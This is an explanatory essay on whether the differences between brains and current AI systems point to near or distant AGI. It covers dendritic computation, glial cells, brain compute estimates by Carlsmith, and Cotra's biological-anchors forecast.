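# Do the differences between brains and AI systems mean AGI is near or far?

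## How differences between brains and AI became an argument about dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Researchers disagree widely about when anyone will build one, and part of their disagreement is about what the differences between brains and AI systems imply. Neuroscientists have described many features of brains that current AI systems lack or have only in a weak form. Brains keep learning throughout life and often need only a few examples. They start out with inborn rewards, and their cells are far more intricate than the units of an artificial network. Optimists expect engineers to soon fill these gaps or make them irrelevant, while pessimists take them as evidence that AGI is far off. Both words refer only to timing, so an optimist may well think that AGI would be a disaster.

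A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The simplest gives a single year, while a more careful one spreads probability over many years, such as a one in ten chance that AGI arrives within five years, an even chance within twenty, and some chance that it never arrives. Every timeline also depends on what its author counts as AGI. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, describe a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task, and say academics have not agreed on what exactly would qualify. The definition matters for arguments from the brain because a forecaster who counts clearing a dinner table among the tasks has to consider hands and balance, which can be left out if only work at a computer counts.

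### Neurons, weights and language models

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells, and the human brain has about 86 billion of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes how they work. A neuron receives molecules called neurotransmitters on branching arms called dendrites. Some of these molecules push the cell towards firing and others hold it back. When the cell fires, a burst of electricity runs down a long fibre called the axon, whose end releases neurotransmitters towards the next cells at junctions called synapses. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that pathways in the brain strengthen with use and weaken without it, so learning consists largely of changes to the connections between neurons.

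An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that sets how easily the unit responds. In the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958, the output was either 1 or 0. For example, a unit of that kind with weights of 0.7 and 0.4 and a b of −1 outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, because the sum is 0.1, which is above zero. If only one input is 1, the sum is below zero and the unit outputs 0. The perceptron learned by changing its weights according to whether its predictions were right.

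Modern networks stack such units in many layers, which makes it harder to work out which weights caused a mistake. Engineers solved that problem with backpropagation. The method works backwards from the output, layer by layer, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large network of this sort trained to predict text. In the first and largest stage, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make the one that actually followed more probable. This repeats over an enormous body of text. Developers usually then train the model with human feedback and with reinforcement learning, in which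 the model tries actions and the training strengthens those that earn reward. The weights normally stay fixed after release.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, contrasts the time scales of living things and LLMs. Living things learn over seconds, hours and years, and over millennia through evolution, whereas an LLM has only two time scales: long, expensive pre-training and fast use that leaves the weights unchanged.

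### Two lists of what AI lacks

Galois, a computer-science research firm, published a brief early statement of the dispute, *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT's release. Galois lists findings that AI researchers have left largely unaddressed. Single neurons probably do more than add up their inputs, and they come in many types. Glial cells, the brain's other large class of cells, take part in learning but have no counterpart in artificial networks. When a brain learns, its synapses grow, swell or wither, and some regions produce new neurons, so the wiring itself changes throughout life, whereas training an artificial network changes only its weights. Human intelligence also depends on the whole brain, including many systems beneath the cortex, the folded outer layer. Galois suspects that AI researchers have overrated the cortex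 because its fairly uniform tissue resembles their networks.

Galois then describes two ways to read the list. Optimists may believe that continued development will soon overcome these challenges, while pessimists may cite them as evidence that AGI, if people can build it at all, will take a long time. The list includes no dates and Galois doesn't add any, so each camp's date comes from a further belief about how hard the missing features are to build or how much they matter.

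Galois' own worry is that neuroscientists' lack of theories about neural circuits may be the ultimate limiting factor for human-like AGI. They understand single cells in great detail, and brain scanning has shown them which large regions take part in which kinds of behaviour. But they have few theories of how circuits of neurons carry out language, complex reasoning or explicit memory, and a programmer who wanted to imitate the brain would need theories at that middle level. Progress on language is evidence against Galois' view. As Fellous and colleagues acknowledge, LLMs have reached human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks, and their developers achieved this without a theory of how the brain's language circuits work.

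Neuroscience has also advanced. In 2023 Galois could name only one animal with a complete connectome, a map of all its neurons and their connections. It was a worm with 302 neurons. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) cite a map of the fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They caution that a connectome does not by itself yield behaviour, so the middle level is still poorly understood.

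Their paper grew out of the 2025 workshop and shares its title with the workshop report. Its 32 authors, who work in neuroscience, robotics, AI and neighbouring fields, name three gaps:

- AI copes badly with the physical world. Systems that can pass the qualifying exam for lawyers still cannot tidy up after a meal.
- AI does not learn continuously and adaptively, as animals do, and this makes it brittle when something new turns up.
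- AI consumes so much energy and data that few organisations can afford to build it, and it cannot run everywhere.

These gaps, the authors write, are "unlikely to close through scaling alone", where scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. They think the gaps come from the design of the systems, so a larger system with the same design would have them too. Today's largest models learn mainly from fixed collections of text, images and video, so nothing in their training resembles picking up an object and feeling its weight. Their training ends before people use them, and making a model larger doesn't change that. The hardware keeps memory and processing apart and uses more energy moving data between them than doing arithmetic.

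Developers have tried to remedy this by letting models look up documents during use and by lengthening the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from thousands to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Zador and colleagues class these as workarounds, because looking up a document doesn't change the model's lasting knowledge and the context window empties between sessions.

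The claim about scaling is narrower than it may look. Developers do not rely on scaling alone, as their remedies show, and an optimist can accept the claim and still expect the missing ideas within a few years. The paper leaves the timing open and calls for alternatives to be ready whether the present approach levels off in three years or in fifteen. It also appeals for money and training places in its own field, which is a reason to scrutinize any step from "brains do it this way" to "AI must do it this way". It traces the major leaps in AI to neuroscience, but backpropagation, on which the training of today's networks depends, did not come directly from that field, as Quanta Magazine notes.

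### Why a gap may not matter

Optimists expect engineers to fill the gaps between brains and AI, and pessimists expect them to fail, but both assume that AGI requires filling them. Galois raises the possibility that it doesn't. Car makers at the start of the twentieth century set out to replace the horse, but they probably spent little time studying horse physiology. An engine and four wheels did the work of lungs, muscles and legs without resembling them.

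The better-known version of this comparison uses aeroplanes and birds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, a newsletter essay that leans against this view, grants that Andrew Lampinen, a DeepMind researcher who defends it, is at least partly right. Evolution had to keep the brain light enough to carry, and engineers don't have that limit. But the essay objects that nobody would seriously propose ignoring biology altogether.

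Philosophers call the underlying principle multiple realizability: the same mental state or function can occur in different materials. Their stock example is pain, which an octopus and a human can presumably both feel although their nervous systems have little in common. The principle fits the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a form of computation, but Galois warns that this view could be mistaken. Scholars once likened the brain to hydraulics, then to electricity, then to telegraph wires, each a leading technology of its day, and the computer may be one more such comparison. The warning matters more for a theory of the mind than for a forecast of AGI, because AGI requires a system that does the work, whether or not it uses the same process as a brain or has mental states at all.

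Multiple realizability establishes only that reasoning could occur in silicon. Engineers may still not have found an arrangement that produces it. The comparison with cars also makes the optimistic case look stronger than it is. Cars replaced horses in one function, transport, and largely on roads that people had surfaced for wheels. They didn't need to graze, heal or reproduce. A machine that has to cover the full range of cognitive work can leave out far less of what brains do.

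David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, provided the usual vocabulary for deciding which part of a brain an engineer has to match. He described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and what steps it uses to turn input into output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr used the example of a cash register, which adds prices at the computational level. At the algorithmic level, it may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying when needed. At the implementation level, it may use cogs or transistors, and a child can follow the same algorithm with a pencil.

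Most of the differences on Galois' list, such as cell types, glia and growing synapses, belong to the implementation level. But learning throughout life is something the system does, so an engineer who uses different parts still has to achieve it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail AI has to copy. In the podcast episode *BI 184 Peter Stratton*, the host of Brain Inspired contrasts a bottom-up approach, which assembles parts as they occur in the brain in the hope of producing cognition, with the top-down approach of current AI, which trains a system on a task and adjusts the design until it passes a test. Stratton starts from the brain's principles of computation, somewhere between the algorithmic and the implementation level. Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist at Newcastle University whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, wants more biology in artificial networks but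 notes that every added detail requires more computing power and energy. He is looking for the "sweet spot" at which the detail is still useful.

### Three questions to put to every gap

The disagreements so far come down to three questions, and anyone who argues from a gap to a date, early or late, has to answer all of them:

1. Does AGI need the feature?
2. Can something else do the feature's job?
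3. How long would it take to supply the feature or its substitute?

Whether AGI needs a feature depends partly on the definition of AGI. Of the gaps that Zador and colleagues name, the case is strongest for learning after training, because much human work involves learning on the job. AGI would need to be able to clear a table only if the definition includes physical work. An inefficient system could still be AGI, so energy use matters only if it makes AGI too expensive to build or run.

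Fellous and colleagues make a much stronger claim about what general intelligence requires. They hypothesise that a body is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient. Part of their evidence is that all the agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But all those examples are also alive, so we can't tell from them which shared feature intelligence depends on. They add that LLMs may already show "simulated" general intelligence, as opposed to the "actual" kind. That distinction may not matter to a forecaster who is interested in the work AI systems do.

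People disagree about whether a workaround is an adequate substitute for what a brain does. Zador and colleagues judge a looked-up document by whether it does what memory does for an animal. An optimist asks only whether a system that can look things up does the job, and a poor imitation of memory may be good enough for that. The same disagreement applies to reasoning. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and he expected biological detail to play a huge role in changing that. Zador and colleagues, though sympathetic to biology, credit the language models of 2026 with solving open problems in mathematics. Even if the models still don't reason as a brain does, they apparently didn't need to in order to solve those problems.

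In Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety, distinguishes the time it would take to understand the brain completely from the time it would take to understand it well enough to build something similar. His reason, given in the blog post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, is that a circuit may work in a hopelessly complicated way, but the useful part of what it does, the relation between its inputs and outputs, cannot be that complicated. A programmer can therefore work out what the circuit is for and write ordinary code that does the same thing.

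Byrnes gives an example of how little a gap between brains and AI reveals, on its own, about when AGI will arrive. Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that produces a rhythm for the stomach muscles. Neuroscientists have a clear map of its connections but, after decades of work, still cannot fully explain how it functions. (Byrnes takes this from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* and says he did not check the studies behind it.) AI lacks this circuit, but how much that delays AGI depends on what AGI needs. If AGI needs no such rhythm, the gap adds nothing to the timeline. If any rhythm will do, Byrnes can write one in a single line of code, and the gap adds a minute. If the rhythm has to arise exactly as it does in the lobster, AGI would probably be decades away, judging by the research so far.

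The lobster circuit is an easy case for Byrnes because anyone can say what it does and programmers already knew how to produce a rhythm. Often, people can state a function without knowing how to program it. For example, "learn new things without losing the old ones" is a clear specification, but researchers are still working on how to meet it. Byrnes is much less confident that his claim holds for the brainstem and hypothalamus, deep brain structures where he locates inborn reactions. An instinct might have helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others, in which case there may be no simple account of what it computes. He also admits that his general view is uncommon, including among people who know far more neuroscience than he does.

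A small formula shows how the answers combine. Assume that people work on all the gaps at once and that no gap has to wait for another. For each gap *i* that stands between current AI and AGI, let *cᵢ* be the time needed to copy the brain's feature and *sᵢ* the time needed to find an adequate substitute. The time *T* until AGI then satisfies

T ≥ maxᵢ min(cᵢ, sᵢ)

Each gap closes by whichever route is faster, copying the brain's feature or replacing it. AGI takes at least as long as the slowest gap takes to close, counting only the features AGI needs. It could take longer, because a system with every listed feature might still fall short, and Galois calls its own list only a small sampling. A pessimist therefore gains little from the length of a list and needs just one necessary feature that is slow both to copy and to replace. An optimist has to show that no such feature exists, listed or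 not.

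## Complex neurons, glial cells and the variety of cell types

A neuron in the cortex does much of its processing in its dendrites before it fires, and a standard artificial neuron has no equivalent. Brains also contain many kinds of neuron, which work alongside glial cells and keep gaining and losing connections. Whether this complexity delays AGI depends on what it does and whether large numbers of simple units can do the same job.

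### How a dendrite computes

*Local processors*, a review of active dendrites and AI, explains that the dendrites of pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex, can produce voltages larger than the sum of their separate inputs. These events, called dendritic spikes, depend on where and when synapses are active. They are why neuroscientists' older view of dendrites as passive cables is wrong for pyramidal neurons. On that view, each input sends a small voltage change towards the cell body, or soma. The changes fade with distance and add together, and the cell fires if the total is high enough.

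One cause is the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many synapses. It lets in little current unless the voltage around it is already raised, so a single active synapse has little effect. When several neighbouring synapses are active within a few tens of milliseconds, they raise the voltage for one another, each lets in more current, and the whole branch responds strongly. The branch has in effect detected a combination of inputs. It passes the result to the soma, which combines it with the results from other branches.

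### XOR in human dendrites

The best-known evidence that dendrites can do more than add up their inputs comes from human tissue. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports a kind of dendritic spike, driven by calcium, that nobody had described before. The researchers found it by placing one electrode on a neuron's soma and another on its dendrite, in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours.

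An ordinary spike is all or nothing, so extra current above the threshold doesn't make it bigger. The new spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold, and they shrank as the input grew. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the soma fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not.

A response that rises and then falls can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

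| x₁ | x₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A standard artificial neuron cannot do this. Suppose it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The four rows of the table then require:

- b ≤ 0
- w₁ + b > 0
- w₂ + b > 0
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is at most zero, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. This contradicts the fourth line, so no choice of weights works. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, a review of dendritic signalling, recounts that the first perceptrons could reproduce AND, OR and NOT but needed an extra layer for XOR.

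The human dendrite avoids the problem because its response falls again when the input is too strong. One active input brings the response to its peak, and adding a second reduces it. Gidon and colleagues measured how dendrites responded to different amounts of current from an electrode and built that response into a computer model with two groups of 25 synapses. In the model, either group alone triggered the calcium spike, and both together weakened it. Galois slightly overstates the evidence in writing that single neurons "can solve the classic XOR problem", because the study showed this in a model and did not record a living dendrite computing XOR.

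The dendritic spikes made the soma fire in 17 of 37 living cells and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20. The team looked more closely at 12 cells in which dendritic spikes came repeatedly and drove the soma, and 4 of them fired less as the current into the dendrite increased.

In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) again used simulation to test how robust the effect is. When inputs arrived at irregular times, the XOR pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs under every condition they repeated. When all the synapses in a group fired at the same instant, the pattern failed completely. They add that only experiments on biological neurons can show whether the full pattern occurs under natural input.

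It is unclear whether these spikes are connected with human intelligence. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, notes that the corresponding rat cells lack the current that produces the spikes. But Matthew Larkum, who led the study, cautioned in a news item republished by ECN, a Berlin neuroscience centre, that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, so humans may not be the unusual case. Gidon and colleagues also mention a report that human neurons in a deeper layer of the cortex have less excitable dendrites than the same cells in rodents.

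Artificial networks can compute XOR with three ordinary units. The first fires if at least one input is on, the second fires if both are on, and the third fires if the first is on and the second is off. A single unit could also compute it if a programmer gave it a function that rises and then falls. The finding does show, however, that counting neurons is a poor way to compare a brain with an artificial network.

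### Imitating one neuron with a network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to find out how many artificial units it would take to match a single neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, and recorded its voltage and when it fired. Then they used backpropagation to train artificial networks to predict both from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The size of the smallest network that could do this is a measure of how complex the neuron's behaviour is.

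They first tried the method on a textbook model of a neuron, which sums its recent inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (one unit between the inputs and the output) imitated it well.

The realistic neuron was much harder to fit, and none of the fully connected networks they tried did it well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. Given one millisecond in which the simulated neuron fired and one in which it didn't, this network would score the firing one higher about 99% of the time. The final version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), says five to eight layers are needed. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a feature from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, where the work was done, converts this into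 roughly 600 to 900 artificial neurons. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, infers that people probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains.

Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these and left only excitatory receptors that don't depend on voltage, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the neuron. They also tested a single branch of a simulated mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses. Its response depended on the order in which the synapses fired, but a network with four hidden units could imitate it. The whole neuron was hard to imitate apparently because it has so many such branches.

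Optimists can find considerable support in this result. A network of ordinary units reproduced the behavior of a very complicated cell, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated. The network's size is also an upper limit on the size needed, because the training may have missed a smaller network that would do as well. And nobody had to explain how the dendrites work to copy what they do.

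But the experiment only measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, and something can be hard to imitate without doing anything useful. For example, a network might have to be enormous to predict the path of every raindrop down a window. ELSC leaves the question of which of these capabilities the brain uses to future work.

The experiment also leaves out learning. The simulated synapses kept the same strengths throughout, so the network copied how a cell responds to its inputs but not how experience changes the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that if a neuron resembles a seven-layer network, only the first layer can learn, because it contains the synapses. The other layers represent the cell's fixed machinery. An engineer might be able to train those layers once and reuse them for every neuron of the same type, but would still need a rule for changing the first layer.

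### Glial cells, cell types and rewiring

Dendrites are only one complication. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog essay, suggests that the brain has "likely thousands" of information-processing mechanisms that AI lacks, and that AGI may need this complexity. The human calcium spike is a point in the essay's favour. Neuroscientists had studied dendrites for decades, almost entirely in rodents, and found the spike only when they looked at human tissue. They will probably make more discoveries like this.

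Evolved mechanisms also need not be tidy. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes writes that a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved electronic circuits instead of designing them is partly why he believes some brain circuits are hopelessly complicated.

Glial cells are the largest omission from artificial neural networks by amount of tissue. Neuroscientists once thought that glia only supported neurons, but Galois cites growing evidence that they take an active part in learning and in changing the strength of synapses. If glia carry information that neurons don't, a network without them may be missing part of the computation. But they may instead supply and repair synapses, which is essential for learning in a brain but may not need a counterpart in a computer. Evidence that learning suffers without healthy glia would fit both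 accounts.

The case for variety among neurons is somewhat better, because researchers have tried it in artificial networks. Real neurons differ in shape, in the chemicals they release and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells. Galois says that V1, a region of the visual cortex, contains 50 types of interneuron, the cells that make local connections. (This may be a mix-up, since the only interneuron study Galois cites is about the spinal cord, where "V1" is the name of a class of cells.) According to Quanta Magazine, Srikanth Ramaswamy's team found in preliminary work in 2024 that networks learned better when the artificial neurons fired at different rates. This suggests that variety helps, but it also shows that programmers can easily add some of it.

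Ramaswamy's team has also considered neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely through the brain and change how whole regions behave over seconds or minutes. In 2025 the team proposed that artificial networks with similar signals would be better at learning continuously. That argument was theoretical, so it is weaker evidence than the result on firing rates.

The variety of cell types may also matter for a reason that has little to do with computing power. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, points out that the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, has more cell types than the cortex. He thinks this shows where evolution has built in the most structure. If he is right, the variety of cell types partly reflects inborn instincts, and an artificial network could need some of those instincts without needing to copy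 the cells.

Brains also change their wiring, partly by adding new neurons, which Galois says happens in the hippocampus and the piriform cortex. *Why Brains Beat AI* claims that a brain unable to rewire itself cannot make creative leaps, and concludes that AI may be unable to replicate human research.

Software can imitate much of this rewiring without physical growth. In a layer where every unit has a weight for every input, a weight of zero is the same as no connection, so training can add or remove connections by moving weights away from zero or back to it. Training makes such changes routinely, and a programmer can also add new units. The more important difference is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, which limits when it learns and has little to do with growing new tissue.

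The claim about creativity also looks weak now. Zador and colleagues credit language models with solving open mathematical problems, and those models do not rewire themselves while they work. Human brains may still need rewiring to have new ideas, but at least some original research doesn't require it.

### Marblestone's reply

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone whether the activity inside cells does more than the synapses do, or is just what a cell needs to do to adjust a synapse. Marblestone said he didn't know but leaned towards the second view, which applies to many of the mechanisms missing from AI.

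Marblestone gave the example of weight normalization, in which a system rescales all the connections into or out of a neuron together. On a computer, a line or two of code can find the numbers and change them. A cell has no central controller with access to every synapse, so it probably has to send a message to its nucleus, which then sends something back to the synapses. A biologist would see many molecular changes, but the algorithm would be no more complicated than the computer's. Marblestone thinks the same may be true when the brain moves a memory elsewhere and frees the original neurons to learn again.

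He allows for exceptions, and finds the most convincing one in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. If a puff of air to the eye regularly follows a flash of light, the cerebellum learns the delay and closes the eye in time. In some cells, the cell body seems to store the length of the delay, so the memory isn't only in the connections. An artificial unit could also have an adjustable delay, but a programmer would first have to know that it was useful.

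This is a good reply to anyone who treats every molecular process as a separate obstacle to AGI. It works less well for undiscovered mechanisms, since we can't say which lines of code would replace them. It also leaves out the hardest part of learning. A computer can easily change a number, but it needs a rule for which numbers to change and by how much, and cells may use a better rule than the ones engineers use.

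### What dendrites add to learning

Engineers can already train networks with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error at the output. A synapse seems to lack this information and can respond only to what happens near it. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), a perspective article, argues that separate dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful learning that uses only local information and doesn't have to alternate between separate phases.

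In some models, a compartment of the dendrite represents the error explicitly. The neuron can then carry its ordinary signal and its teaching signal at the same time, and each synapse can use both. Other researchers have connected this idea directly to backpropagation. *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences in a cerebellar Purkinje cell* cites a proposal by Lillicrap and colleagues for how dendrites could implement backpropagation, and a model in which Payeur and colleagues got this to work.

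If dendrites exist mainly to make something like backpropagation possible in living tissue, they solve a problem that computers don't have, because software can send an error signal directly to any weight. Dendrites would then matter for building brain-like chips, but AGI on ordinary hardware could do without them. However, neuroscientists don't know what learning rule the brain uses. In the same interview with Patel, Marblestone said the brain might use crude versions of backpropagation or a different algorithm altogether. The second possibility would better support pessimism about near-term AGI, particularly if the unknown rule explains why people need so few examples.

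The most direct way to find out what dendrites contribute is to add them to artificial networks and compare the results. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and most of the gains are in efficiency. *Dendritic Computing with Multi-Gate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors* (Islam, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used measurements of real devices to simulate hardware in which each unit has branches that process their inputs separately. The simulated networks outperformed networks without dendrites that had about 17 times as many trainable weights. *Dendritic Convolution for Noise Image Recognition* (2025) describes similar benefits from an earlier design, the dendritic artificial neural network. Copying the sparse connections of real dendrites greatly reduces the number of trainable weights this network needs to classify images and makes it less prone to overfitting (memorizing its training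 examples instead of learning what they have in common).

Comparing networks of different sizes can mislead, because the larger one may simply have more weights than the task needs. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) therefore gives its dendritic and ordinary networks the same number of parameters. On one task, networks whose units had deep, branching dendrites beat the ordinary ones. Networks with flat dendrites, which lack successive levels of branching, did about as well as the ordinary ones, so the advantage came from the tree structure rather than from dendrites in general. The deep trees stayed ahead only until performance levelled off at high parameter counts, which suggests that on this task a developer could make up for the missing dendrites with a larger network.

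Dendrites may also help a network cope with poor input. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), from a Harvard institute, trained networks to classify images and identified features of dendrites that made the networks less sensitive to corrupted input. It examined shunting inhibition, in which an inhibitory input divides the signal on a branch instead of subtracting from it. However, this reduced accuracy on dim but otherwise clean images unlike those used in training. Letting the network adjust how much its dendrites leaked recovered part of the lost accuracy.

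These results are encouraging for engineers who want smaller or more robust networks, but they give much less support to the view that AGI has to wait for better artificial neurons. The dendritic networks are small compared with language models, and saving weights is useful mainly when weights are scarce. A task on which dendritic networks stayed ahead however large ordinary networks became would be strong evidence for a late AGI date. A large and lasting reduction in the amount of training data needed would also be strong evidence, but having fewer weights does not guarantee that, and the gains measured so far are mostly reductions in the number of weights.

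## The brain's computing power and energy use

If one cortical neuron does as much computation as several hundred artificial ones, matching a brain takes more computing power than we would estimate by treating each neuron as one artificial neuron. Forecasters have tried to work out how much, so that they can compare it with the computing power companies own and how fast companies are buying more. This is the most direct way anyone has found to use a fact about brains to predict when AGI will arrive. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s means operations per second.

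### Estimating the brain's FLOP/s

Early forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when affordable hardware would equal the brain. Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform every cognitive task a brain can do in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares his task to planning a brick bridge with only one old bridge to study. He could count its bricks to find a number that is enough, but he would not learn the minimum needed.

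Carlsmith relied most on a method that adds up the signals between cells. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by 14 zeros), and he thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike on the next cell:

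(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, a range that covers some models of computation in dendrites. Over 10¹¹ neurons, this again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning would plausibly fit within the same budget, partly because many of its processes are slow. Glial cells and other kinds of signalling may matter, but he expected them to add little to the total because they are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary spikes.

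He then checked the range against other methods:

| Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec's simple model of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Deep networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| The brain's 20 watts and the minimum energy for erasing a bit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

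The row on image classifiers shows how rough these checks are. The network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image, so classifying ten images a second, roughly the human pace, takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that fully human performance would take 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the brain uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity on such a task. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". The energy limit isn't conclusive either, because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's, and in theory a machine can compute a great deal while erasing very few bits.

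Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The neuron study by Beniaguev and colleagues is one basis for the higher figure, since running a deep network for every neuron in the brain might take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found stronger reasons for going below his main range than for going above it. But he is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

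FLOP/s also don't measure memory or how fast data moves. Carlsmith notes that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

In 2020, Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 and could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them could reach Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If he is right, a small company could already afford hardware able to run something as capable as a brain, but the software was missing. Developers now create this kind of software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier Carlsmith mentions uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more.

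### From FLOP to a date

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative AI". In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. This differs from AGI, because a system could do most human cognitive work for some time before the economy grew that fast, and a system with large gaps in its abilities might still cause such growth.

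Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She then projected when someone would be willing and able to pay for that computation, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms.

She estimated the training requirement using six reference points, or anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) performs 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Another anchor bases the number of adjustable parameters on the size of the human genome.

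The remaining three start from the brain's processing power but assume that the system learns like a present-day neural network. Cotra's formula for the training requirement is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of its own experience. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less efficient. *P* is the number of parameters, centred on 3 × 10¹⁴. *K* × *P*^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, with *K* and α taken from experiments on smaller networks. *H* is the effective horizon length. *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, defines this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse.

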